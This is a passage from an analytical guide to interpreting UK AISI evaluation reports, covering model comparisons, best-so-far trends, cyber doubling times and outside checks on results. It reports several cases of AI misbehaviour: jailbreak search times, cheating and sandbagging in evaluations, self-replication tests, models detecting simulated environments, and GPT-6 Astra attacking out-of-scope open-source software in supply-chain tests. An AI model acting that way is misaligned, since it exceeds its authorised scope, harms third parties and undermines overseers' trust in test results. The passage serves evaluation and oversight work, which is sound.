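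The gap in access may also have affected the main table, since the monitor reads reasoning as well as actions. AISI does not say what the monitor could read for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If it had less to read, it probably missed more of their attempts. In that case, GPT-5.4's true rate would be higher still, and GPT-5.5's place below GPT-5.6 Sol would be even less certain than the margins suggest.

Access can also differ between models from one company. AISI quoted raw reasoning from Mythos Preview in this study, but its report on the July incident, published two weeks later, included only summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning.

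### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes had already encountered most of these problems in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They ran older "reference" models alongside each new model to find out what it added to those already available. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and later compared o1 with all four.

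Each institute ran its own tests. The American institute used Cybench, a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench, and nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model. AISI used 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them private, and 14 tasks in software, AI development and general reasoning. AISI withheld its biology results both times. The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet.

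The upgraded Sonnet appears in both reports, so readers can see how much its scores changed between November and December. The December figures come from the report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet, November | Upgraded Sonnet, December | o1, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Pass@1 | 26.5% | 29.8% | 34.5% |
| Cybench, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| AISI cyber, non-expert level, Pass@10 | 90% | 90% | 79% |
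| AISI cyber, apprentice level, Pass@10 | 36% | 46% | 46% or 36% |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57% | 49% at most | 48% |
| AISI software tasks | 66% | 67% | 50% |

The MLAgentBench row shows how comparing scores from different reports can mislead. Sonnet led o1 by one point at most in the December test, which both models took, but Sonnet's November score was nine points above o1's. Between the two tests, the American institute raised the number of attempts per task from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100, and limited agents' tool-running time to 120 minutes. The November test also used a pre-release checkpoint of Sonnet instead of the released version.

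The December report gives conflicting figures for o1 at apprentice level. The summary gives 46%, the same as Sonnet, but the detailed results give 36% on 13 tasks. Five successes out of 13 would be 38%, so the lower figure may come from a different set of tasks. With 13 tasks, each one changes the score by almost eight points, so even a real ten-point gap would be little evidence that one model is better than the other.

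Both reports warn that their comparisons across models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". For the first test, the institutes tuned their agents mainly to the two versions of Sonnet to get a cautious estimate of whether the new model was much more capable than its rivals. They acknowledged that this tuning could create arbitrary differences. They also gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, without adjusting for running costs.

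In the o1 comparison, the new model was at a disadvantage. The institutes tested an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and their changes to the agent may not have fully fixed these problems. This version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release.

Readers can better judge which results to trust if they know which model the test setup favoured. Sonnet did no better than o1-preview on Cybench even with agents tuned to Sonnet, which is fairly good evidence that it was not far ahead. Sonnet's lead over o1 on AISI's software tasks is weaker evidence of a difference in ability, because trouble with tools could explain o1's low score. o1's lead on Cybench is more credible because it came first despite that trouble.

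That lead comes from only 40 tasks. At Pass@10, o1 solved 18 and Sonnet 14, with a standard error of about eight percentage points on each score. These errors mostly reflect how the scores might change with a different selection of tasks, rather than uncertainty about the results on these 40. o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus four that Sonnet did not. If the two models were equally good, the same model would solve all four tasks on which they differed about one time in eight. This suggests that o1 is better but does not establish it, and the calculation does not account for the effect of a different scaffold.

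The two institutes still compare models in this way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026, found that the Chinese model trailed the leading closed American ones. That month AISI also reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A gap in months is easier to understand than a gap in scores, but it depends on the same choices of tasks, budget and scaffold.

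### Checks in order

A reader should begin with the differences that can rule out a comparison altogether, and leave the arithmetic until last.

1. See whether both scores come from the same report. If they do not, look for a third model that appears in both. The change in its score gives a rough idea of how much the set-ups alone can matter.
2. Confirm the exact version of each model and the list of tasks, including any that the testers dropped.
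3. Find out what counted as a success: how many attempts and submissions the testers allowed, and whether they removed runs in which the model cheated.
4. Compare the limits on tokens, messages and time. If a score was still rising when the testers stopped, treat it as a minimum.
5. Ask which model the testers designed the scaffold for. A lead for that model deserves some suspicion, while a lead for its rival is more convincing.
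6. Check which safeguards were on for each model and, if the report explains the models' behaviour, whether the testers could read the reasoning of all of them.
7. Calculate the margin for the difference between the scores, and widen it if the runs include repeated attempts at the same tasks. If the report does not give the number of runs, treat a gap of a few points as a tie.

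## Comparing results over time

A trend combines results from many tests that an institute ran over several years, usually while it was also changing its tools, its limits and the versions of the models it tested. Anything that can spoil a comparison between two models can therefore also distort a trend. AISI's main publication on trends is even harder to interpret because it does not name any of the models.

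### How AISI draws a "best so far" line

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 summarises research on more than 30 systems and covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Before this report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI wrote in the report that it wanted to illustrate general trends, "not to benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and that readers should not treat the report as a forecast.

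Many of its charts use what AISI calls "best-so-far" lines, which show the highest score reached by any model released up to each date. The line rises only when a new model beats the record. Suppose five models score, in order of release, 10%, 25%, 18%, 40% and 22%. The line runs 10%, 25%, 25%, 40%, 40%, and it would be the same if the third and fifth models had scored zero.

A government that wants to know the most an attacker could get out of any model needs this kind of line. It is less useful for judging what a typical model can do, since the five models in the example average only 23%. It also does not show which companies made the progress. If one company built both record-breaking models, its rivals may not have improved at all.

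A best-so-far line can never fall, so it does not show setbacks. In July 2026 AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. Such setbacks could affect a company that replaces an old model with a new one.

Chance also pushes the line upwards. Suppose AISI tests five equally good models, each with a true success rate of 50%, and luck typically moves a score by five percentage points in either direction. The first model will score 50% on average, but the best of the five will average about 56%. The line would then rise by about six points even though the models had not improved. This is a reason to ignore small rises, but it matters little for one as large as the rise from 9% to 50% on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks between late 2023 and 2025.

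A flat stretch can also reflect which models were tested, because the line includes only those that AISI was able to test. A model that a developer withheld, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1, cannot raise the line.

The charts contain some clues to the models' identities. AISI plots models by release date, and some charts mark which ones are "reasoning models", trained to work through a problem step by step. Readers can narrow down the candidates for each step in a chart by comparing these details with public release dates. But different models may hold the record on different tests, so identifying the model at one step does not identify the models at the others.

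### Dates, error bars and subsets

AISI explains in its appendix that its charts date each model by its first release, even where it tested a later checkpoint. It tested later checkpoints of some models released before 2025, and warns that it may be underestimating the pace of improvement as a result. For example, a company might release a model in March 2023 that would have scored 5%, then update it in November to a version that scores 15%. If AISI tests the November version but plots its score in March, the starting score is ten percentage points too high and later progress looks slower than it was.

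Some points on the charts come from checkpoints that AISI tested before public release or with safeguards different from the public version's. AISI does not mark these points. It also withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

Two models' error bars can overlap even when one model is clearly better on the tasks tested. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model, worked out the success rate for each task, and calculated the standard error as *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of those rates and *n* is the number of tasks. This measures how much the score might change with a different selection of tasks. Suppose a model always solves 13 of 25 tasks and never solves the other 12. Its score is 52%, with a standard error of about ten points. A later model that always solves the same 13 and two more scores 60%, and the two error bars overlap.

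Scores may rise over time partly because the testers improve their methods. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens to reach a success rate of 25%. If AISI tested older models with weaker scaffolds and did not retest them, some of the apparent progress between models comes from better scaffolds. AISI does not appear to say in the report whether it repeated the older tests. AISI also notes that it often could not train models further, did not use as much computing power as it could have, and did not always build a special scaffold, so it may have underestimated what models could do.

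Some of the best-known figures come from subsets of tests. The report's summary says that success on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI based this on 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench, and does not explain in the summary why it chose those 11. A model that succeeded 60% of the time on them could average anywhere from 33% over all 20, if it always failed the other nine, to 78%, if it always passed them.

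An average is also a poor guide to whether a model could copy itself in practice, because the model would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. AISI found that the best models were good at early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and stay there. Suppose there are four independent, equally weighted stages, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at two of them and 30% of the time at the other two. Its average is 60%, but its chance of completing all four is about 7% (0.9² × 0.3²).

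For one of its cyber ranges, AISI showed results for the first three of nine flags. It rated the first as suitable for a technical non-expert and the next two as apprentice-level. It tested each flag separately, so a model could attempt the third without having found the first two. The chart has a row for each model, but AISI's PDF edition gives only the years from 2022 to 2025 to identify them. Readers can see that newer models did better on the easiest flag, but not how far any model would have got in a full attack.

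Relative scores can also make a trend look steeper than it is. AISI reported that models exceed its expert baseline in biology by up to 60%. The experts scored 38% on that test, so the best model scored about 61%, or 23 percentage points higher.

### Model A and Model B

The report's most quoted finding about safeguards compares two unnamed models. AISI's testers tried to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to comply with many kinds of harmful request, in this case about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes and an already public weakness to break Model A, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break Model B, which was released six months later. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which AISI rounds to 40. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well, with success rates of 98% on Model A and 89% on Model B.

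AISI's report describes the two models only as leading systems released six months apart. A UK government press release said that the time had risen "from minutes to several hours between model generations". The word "generations" suggests an older and a newer model from the same family. The press release also called the change a roughly 40-fold improvement, which encouraged the obvious reading that safeguards became 40 times stronger in half a year.

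When an earlier and a later model come from different companies, the later one may take longer to break even if neither company has improved its safeguards. Suppose one company's models take ten minutes to break in both spring and autumn, and another's take seven hours in both seasons. An institute that tests the first company's spring model and the second company's autumn model will find a roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed.

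This possibility is realistic because AISI found similar differences elsewhere in the report. Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available attacks while others took experts many hours to break, which AISI attributed mainly to how much effort companies had made. It also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). AISI credits several companies with adding new layers of protection during the period, which supports the other reading, and both readings could be true of Model A and Model B.

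AISI could have settled the question without naming anyone, by stating whether the two models came from the same developer. This would have revealed little, because several companies released more than one leading model in 2024 and 2025.

The figure of 40 is also uncertain because AISI does not say how many times it repeated the search on each model. The length of a single search depends a good deal on luck and on who is doing it. If a tester is equally likely to find an attack in any minute, one search per model would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. Model B was very probably harder to break, especially as it took a new kind of attack, but the evidence does not show that it was 40 times harder.

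The result also does not extend to safeguards in general. Biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, and AISI saw much less progress in other areas and in open-weight models. The press release gives the 40-fold figure without limiting it to biological misuse. It also describes the first expert-level cyber task that a model completed as needing "up to 10 years of experience", but AISI defines expert-level tasks as needing at least ten.

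### The doubling time of cyber tasks

AISI's best-known trend is the growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. It runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve passes a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%, is the model's "time horizon". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. AISI then plots the horizons of the leading models against time and fits an exponential curve. If the horizon grows from *h*₁ to *h*₂ in *m* months, the doubling time is *m* ÷ log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁).

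In the Trends Report, the 50% horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, and AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months. Readers need the individual data points to reproduce that estimate, because the two rounded figures are not enough. A rise from exactly ten minutes to exactly one hour over 28 months would give a doubling time of about 11 months. A doubling time of eight months would require the horizon to grow about elevenfold over the same period.

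In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its earlier estimate was eight months for both the 50% and 80% horizons, so the change from 50% to 80% does not explain the difference. At the newer rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier rate.

The different periods measured may explain some of the difference between the estimates. AISI measured the newer rate from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, whereas the chart in the Trends Report goes back at least to early 2023. If the horizon doubled every 11 months for 20 months, and then every 4.7 months for the next eight, the average doubling time over the whole 28 months would be about eight months. Both of AISI's estimates could then be correct, and the acceleration would have begun a year before the Trends Report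 appeared. AISI does not separate the effect of new models from the effect of a later starting date.

By May 2026, two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had gone well beyond both trends. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it did not publish a new doubling time that included them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that AISI had revised its estimates upwards twice, but AISI had replaced the doubling time only once.

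AISI was cautious partly because the test was almost too easy for the two models. Only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. When a model solves nearly every task, the results can show that its horizon is long but not how long. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest, and it had few human timings for the longest six.

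The trend before these two models seems more reliable. When AISI recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. METR used different tasks, so errors in AISI's tasks cannot explain the agreement, though both organisations tested many of the same kinds of model and used similar methods.

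The token budget has a greater effect than the choice of models. AISI gave every model 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different years would be comparable. This was reasonable while models gained little from extra tokens. But in March 2026 AISI reported that, since about November 2025, leading models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The fixed limit therefore makes the recent trend look slower than it would with a larger budget.

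AISI measured this effect in July 2026. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month figure applied to those models, the larger budget would shorten it to about 2.9 months. The horizon of the leading models rose from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure needs caution because the longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, it was extrapolating beyond those it had tested. AISI had also written in May that horizons became impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million-token limit. The July estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical method that still gives an answer when a model solves nearly every task, but the answer depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

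An outsider who wanted to recompute the doubling time from the beginning would need the following.

| Input | What AISI has made public |
|---|---|
| The tasks | The skills they test and their four difficulty levels, but not the full set of tasks |
| Human time for each task | How many AISI timed and how many it estimated; a July 2026 chart plots 78 tasks without labels |
| Each model's success rate on each task | Averages by difficulty level, and results on the six longest tasks for two models |
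| Models and release dates | No names in the Trends Report; many names in the 2026 posts |
| Token limit and number of runs | 2.5 million tokens; ten runs for older models and five for newer ones |
| Agent software | A "simple agent scaffold", without full settings |
| Method of fitting | The general method, taken from METR, and the 80% threshold |

The run counts come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). From public information, an outsider can repeat the last step by reading the horizons off a chart and fitting a new curve, but cannot check the horizons themselves. Knowing the models' names helps even with fitting the curve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* lists GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 among the models in AISI's July chart, so a reader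 can look up their release dates and see how the curve changes if one is left out.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows the limits of working from charts. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and had to read many of AISI's scores off published plots. It left out one of Mythos Preview's range results because AISI had reported how often the model finished but not its average progress.

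### Two checkpoints called Mythos Preview

Naming the models would solve many of the problems with the Trends Report, but a name does not always identify what AISI tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

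A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A reader who knew only the product name might have thought that AISI had corrected its earlier result or that the results differed by chance.

Luck is hard to rule out on The Last Ones alone. The 95% range for the true success rate is about 11–60% for three successes in ten attempts, and about 31–83% for six. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better in about 18% of such comparisons. Cooling Tower provides some further evidence. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts there and failed them all, equally good checkpoints would give the newer one a lead of three successes in about 11% of cases. Together, the two results make a real improvement likely, and AISI concluded that later versions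 of the same model can "meaningfully change" its estimates.

The checkpoints' later names add to the confusion. Epoch AI calls the older one "early" and the newer one "April", because Anthropic supplied the newer version to selected partners on 7 April. But AISI's April post contains the results for the "early" version, and its May post contains those for the "April" version. Epoch AI found that this had misled readers. People who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were often looking at tests of the early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skills (90% range of three to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

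Scores can also change without any announced change of checkpoint. In its April post, AISI gave Mythos Preview a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks. When AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, Digital Today reported 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 therefore scored slightly below Mythos Preview's April figure but above its later one. AISI may have changed the tasks or repeated the runs. Digital Today also reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, whereas AISI's May post gives three of ten.

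A checkpoint's date matters most when a chart has a line showing the best score so far. Under the rule in the Trends Report's appendix, both versions of Mythos Preview would appear at the same release date, and the line would be higher at that date. If the chart didn't name the models, readers could not tell whether a new model or a new version of an old one had raised the line. Giving each checkpoint's date beside its score would avoid this without revealing the developer.

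### No second edition by December 2026

AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, and the government said in its press release that the report would become a regular publication. No second edition seems to have appeared. AISI's list of posts did not include one in late November 2026, and its website still directed readers to the first edition in early December, so it is unknown whether a new edition would name the models.

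In the meantime, AISI has published updates on single topics, several of which name the models tested. In the Trends Report, AISI estimated from other organisations' data that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Its own comparison of cyber skills in July 2026 named the models and put the gap at four to seven months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Because the models are named, readers can check the four-month gap against the release dates. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5, which puts the gap at about seven months, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

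These two estimates are not directly comparable, because the first ("four to eight" months) concerns general ability and the second ("four to seven") only cyber skills. Together they make the gap seem to have narrowed only slightly, but AISI's own figures for cyber skills show a larger change, from a gap of six to ten months during most of 2025 to one of four to seven months in mid-2026.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) examine how easily overseers can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The researchers used AISI's pre-deployment tests and found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The abstract does not name the models.

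Without a new edition, people keep citing old figures. In June 2026, Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states* still gave the doubling time for some cyber skills as roughly eight months, although AISI had published the 4.7-month estimate in May. Anyone quoting a doubling time should include the date of the estimate, the period it covers and the token limit.

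Statements that something has not happened also go out of date. In December 2025 the government wrote that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". Seven months later, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Both the models and the search had changed in between. For the Trends Report, AISI had checked about 2,700 transcripts for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), which is a different behaviour from cheating. After the July incident, AISI began scanning older transcripts. This scan could help to separate the two explanations because it applies the same search to models of different ages, but AISI would have to publish the results by model and date.

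## Checking a published result from outside

People outside an institute can check a result by reading the report for inconsistencies, comparing it with the developer's account, or rerunning public tasks on the public model. To go further, they need to inspect the transcripts or have a third party review the test with inside access. The institute, and usually the developer, has to agree to either.

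### Reading for consistency

A close reading is free and can uncover mistakes, such as AISI's contradictory statements about Green, but it can't show that a score is correct, because testers can report a wrong score without contradicting themselves.

Readers can often check a published result with simple arithmetic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AISI's July incident, measured how often each of eight models tried to attack software outside the test during 100 simulated hacking challenges. Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs. AISI had run each challenge five times in an earlier round, which would make 500 runs per model. But one attack in 500 runs is 0.2% and two are 0.4%, so Mythos 5.1 must have had a different number of runs. The result could still be correct, but readers need the actual number of runs to calculate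 a margin of error.

A reader can also check which runs a percentage leaves out. AISI reported that two models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would give GPT-6 Astra 92%, so leaving it out makes little difference. The small number of runs matters more, since even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

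Readers who rely on press coverage should also check whether an odd phrase comes from AISI. For example, Mathur calls the Zero Energy network "weakly defended", although AISI hardened it and Mathur's own sentence mentions its stronger security controls.

### Comparing with the developer's account

When the developer's account agrees with the institute's, readers learn that the developer doesn't dispute the facts, but the agreement isn't independent confirmation if both accounts use the same records. For example, OpenAI repeated AISI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in July, and attributed the finding to AISI.

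A disagreement can reveal more, because it must have a cause. The clearest case is AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI and AISI published very different figures within a month of each other.

AISI tested whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on. It gave the model a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI then measured how often the model went outside the challenge and attacked open-source software. Other language models simulated the network, the internet and the people, so no real system was at risk. AISI had OpenAI's cyber filters switched off for the test.

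OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives the result as 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Later that month, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) gave AISI's own figures of 29% for Astra, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two more exactly, as 29.2% and 6.3%. The follow-up to the July incident contains a third set of figures.

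| | System card, 3 September | AISI's report, 28 September | AISI's follow-up, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Not stated | 90 | 100 |
| Runs of Astra | 499 | About 450 | Not stated |
| Astra attacked | 12.0% | 29.2% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol attacked | Not stated | 6.3% | 7% |
| Astra attacked when told that anything unlisted was out of scope | 2 of 500 runs | 4 of 49 runs, on ten selected scenarios | Not stated |

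### Why the Astra figures differ

Chance cannot explain the gap between 12.0% and 29.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be about five percentage points. Even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the margin would be about 11 points, well below the observed difference of 17 points.

Souly and colleagues give part of the explanation. The results in the system card came from an early version of the test, in which Astra sometimes noticed that its surroundings were simulated. AISI then made the simulation more realistic by giving the language model that played the surroundings tools for details it tended to get wrong, new instructions for catching its own errors, and more turns to fix them. AISI didn't report how much of the rise came from any of these changes.

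The choice of scenarios makes the gap look smaller than it is. AISI started with 100 scenarios and ran each five times, so the 499 runs in the system card probably covered all of them. For its September figure, AISI left out the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. Adding them back gives about 157 attacks in 500 runs, or 31%, close to the 32% in the October follow-up. The fairest comparison is therefore probably 12% against 31%, provided that AISI did not rewrite the scenarios in between.

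Different definitions may also have contributed. AISI counted a run if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project, even if a simulated maintainer blocked it. Help Net Security wrote that Astra "completed" an attack in 29.2% of runs, which a reader could take to mean that the code got into the project. OpenAI listed several malicious actions, including the use of fake identities, and then gave 60 of 499 as the count for "this behavior". If that count included runs in which Astra never tried to deliver code, the rise between the versions was even larger. AISI also sorted the runs into stages after seeing them, so the early count may not have used the same categories.

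Neither document identifies the checkpoint, so OpenAI could have supplied a newer one for the later runs. AISI also doesn't say whether it changed Astra's instructions. Outsiders can establish that AISI changed the test between the two figures, but not what explains the size of the gap.

The attack rates under explicit instructions, 0.4% (2 of 500) and later 8% (4 of 49), are not directly comparable, because AISI measured the second only on the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks. If Astra had attacked in none of the other 90, the rate over all 100 would have been about 0.8%.

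It is also unclear what the rise shows about Astra. If the model attacked only when it detected that its targets were fake, a more realistic simulation should have led to fewer attacks, but the rate more than doubled. This is weak evidence because AISI changed several things at once and Astra still detected the simulation. In the October follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Souly and colleagues thought this awareness might partly explain why Astra attacked more often than earlier models, but they could not tell how much.

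### Two rankings of Astra and Sol

OpenAI's account also differs from AISI's on whether Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it does, but Astra went out of scope more often than Sol in AISI's test.

Both results could be correct, because the tests put the forbidden targets in different places. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut inside the test system and gave the models extremely hard problems. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra made none. In AISI's test, the forbidden targets were on the simulated internet. Astra may have learned to leave test infrastructure alone but not other people's software. OpenAI warned that the absence of attacks in its test did not show that Astra would respect every boundary. OpenAI's general claim about scope is therefore broader than the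 combined evidence supports.

A reader of the system card could not have noticed the conflict, because the passage on AISI's test has no figure for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page published on the same day, repeats the favourable comparison and doesn't mention AISI's findings. AISI may not have had a figure for Sol by 3 September. But OpenAI added six entries to the card's change log between 9 and 29 September, and none mentions AISI's test.

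### Rerunning the test

An outsider who reruns a test can find out whether the reported behaviour occurs and roughly how often. AISI's report on Astra is unusually helpful for this because it includes the full starting instructions for five randomly chosen scenarios, the turn limit and the number of runs. AISI used an internal version of Petri, a tool for simulating an agent's surroundings, but a public version is also available.

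Readers can learn from the printed instructions without running them. In one example, AISI listed two subnetworks as in scope and another subnetwork and a scoring machine as out of scope, but didn't mention the internet. When AISI added a sentence placing everything unlisted out of scope, attacks across the ten selected scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on an ambiguity in the instructions. The ambiguity doesn't excuse the behaviour, because a person hired to test a company's network would be expected to know that the rest of the internet was off limits.

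A rerun on the public model would be a different test because OpenAI's filters would be on. Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked much of what they saw, so if an outsider found no attacks, the filters might be the reason. AISI also had access to Astra's raw reasoning, which an outsider couldn't read.

Five scenarios are also too few to establish the attack rate. An outsider who got the filters switched off might run each scenario five times and see five attacks in 25 runs. If the scenarios were typical and the runs independent, the chance of exactly this result would be about 10% at a true rate of 12% and about 11% at a true rate of 29%. The rerun would confirm that Astra attacks, but it would not help the outsider choose between OpenAI's figure and AISI's.

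Even this check is impossible for Zero Energy, because AISI does not appear to have released the range. The nearest substitute is a public hacking challenge, which can show whether a model is good at hacking but not whether it could break into that network.

### Inspecting the transcripts

Besides exposing cheating, full transcripts of the Astra test would let a reader check the language model that generated the simulated environment during each run. That model could have made the forbidden route easier than it would be in reality, or drawn Astra's attention to it. Based on automated graders and their own reading, Souly and colleagues believe that the prompts did not encourage Astra to attack. An outsider could check this only by reading full transcripts, including the simulated replies.

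AISI published excerpts that its researchers had picked by hand. In the October follow-up, they chose excerpts for clarity from a small random sample of examples that an automated classifier had flagged. The second method gives readers a better idea of what the excerpts represent, but neither method shows how common a pattern is.

A model's reasoning can also be wrong about the facts. Astra dismissed one file fingerprint as fake, reasoning that it was 63 characters long, but AISI counted 64. Transcripts may be unreliable too. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined in the Hugging Face investigation were spoofed. A careful reviewer would therefore also want logs that the agent could not alter.

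AISI has released tools for this work, including Inspect Scout, for analysing transcripts, and Transect, for following an agent's actions and checking an interpretation against the record. Outsiders can use these tools on their own tests, but they don't have the transcripts for most of AISI's results.

### Review by a third party

A reviewer with inside access can combine all these checks and also judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A reviewer could find such faults in a test without rerunning it.

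The closest thing to such a review of AISI's own work is METR's planned review of the July incident. According to AISI, the two organisations were still settling the scope on 4 August. By the October follow-up, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and access it needed. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December.

Anthropic has also examined the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an agreement that let a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group read redacted ones. This shows that AISI can share sensitive transcripts without publishing them. But Anthropic built the model that took most of the unsanctioned actions, so it has an interest in how people interpret them. METR has less at stake, although it also relies on Anthropic for access to models.

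How much METR's review can establish will depend on its terms. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, one reader argued that the investigation was not independent because OpenAI could redact what it did not like. OpenAI did have a good deal of control, and the investigators couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to research. But they did examine records that nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have seen. In the July review, AISI will be the organisation whose conduct is under examination, as OpenAI was in the earlier investigation. A statement of what AISI and Anthropic were allowed to remove would help readers judge the review.

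The external advisory panel that AISI was setting up in May 2024 could have provided more regular review. Neither AISI's post on the July incident nor its report on Astra mentions any review by the panel. The panel may have worked without being credited, but readers cannot count its approval as a check unless AISI says what the panel saw.

### Parliament and freedom of information

Parliamentary committees can question AISI about matters that its reports leave out. De Zoete's letter acknowledging that AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that this can work. Committees are better suited to establishing such facts than to checking a score. A committee could, for example, ask how many tests AISI has completed in total, which outsiders need to know to estimate how far developers' consent might distort the published record.

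Anyone can also request information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers AISI because it is part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department would be most likely to cite the exemptions below, judging by the kinds of information AISI restricts rather than by actual refusals.

- Section 24 covers national security, and section 23 covers information that comes from or relates to the security bodies. These include GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs.
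- Section 41 covers information that someone gave the department in confidence, such as a developer's description of its filters.
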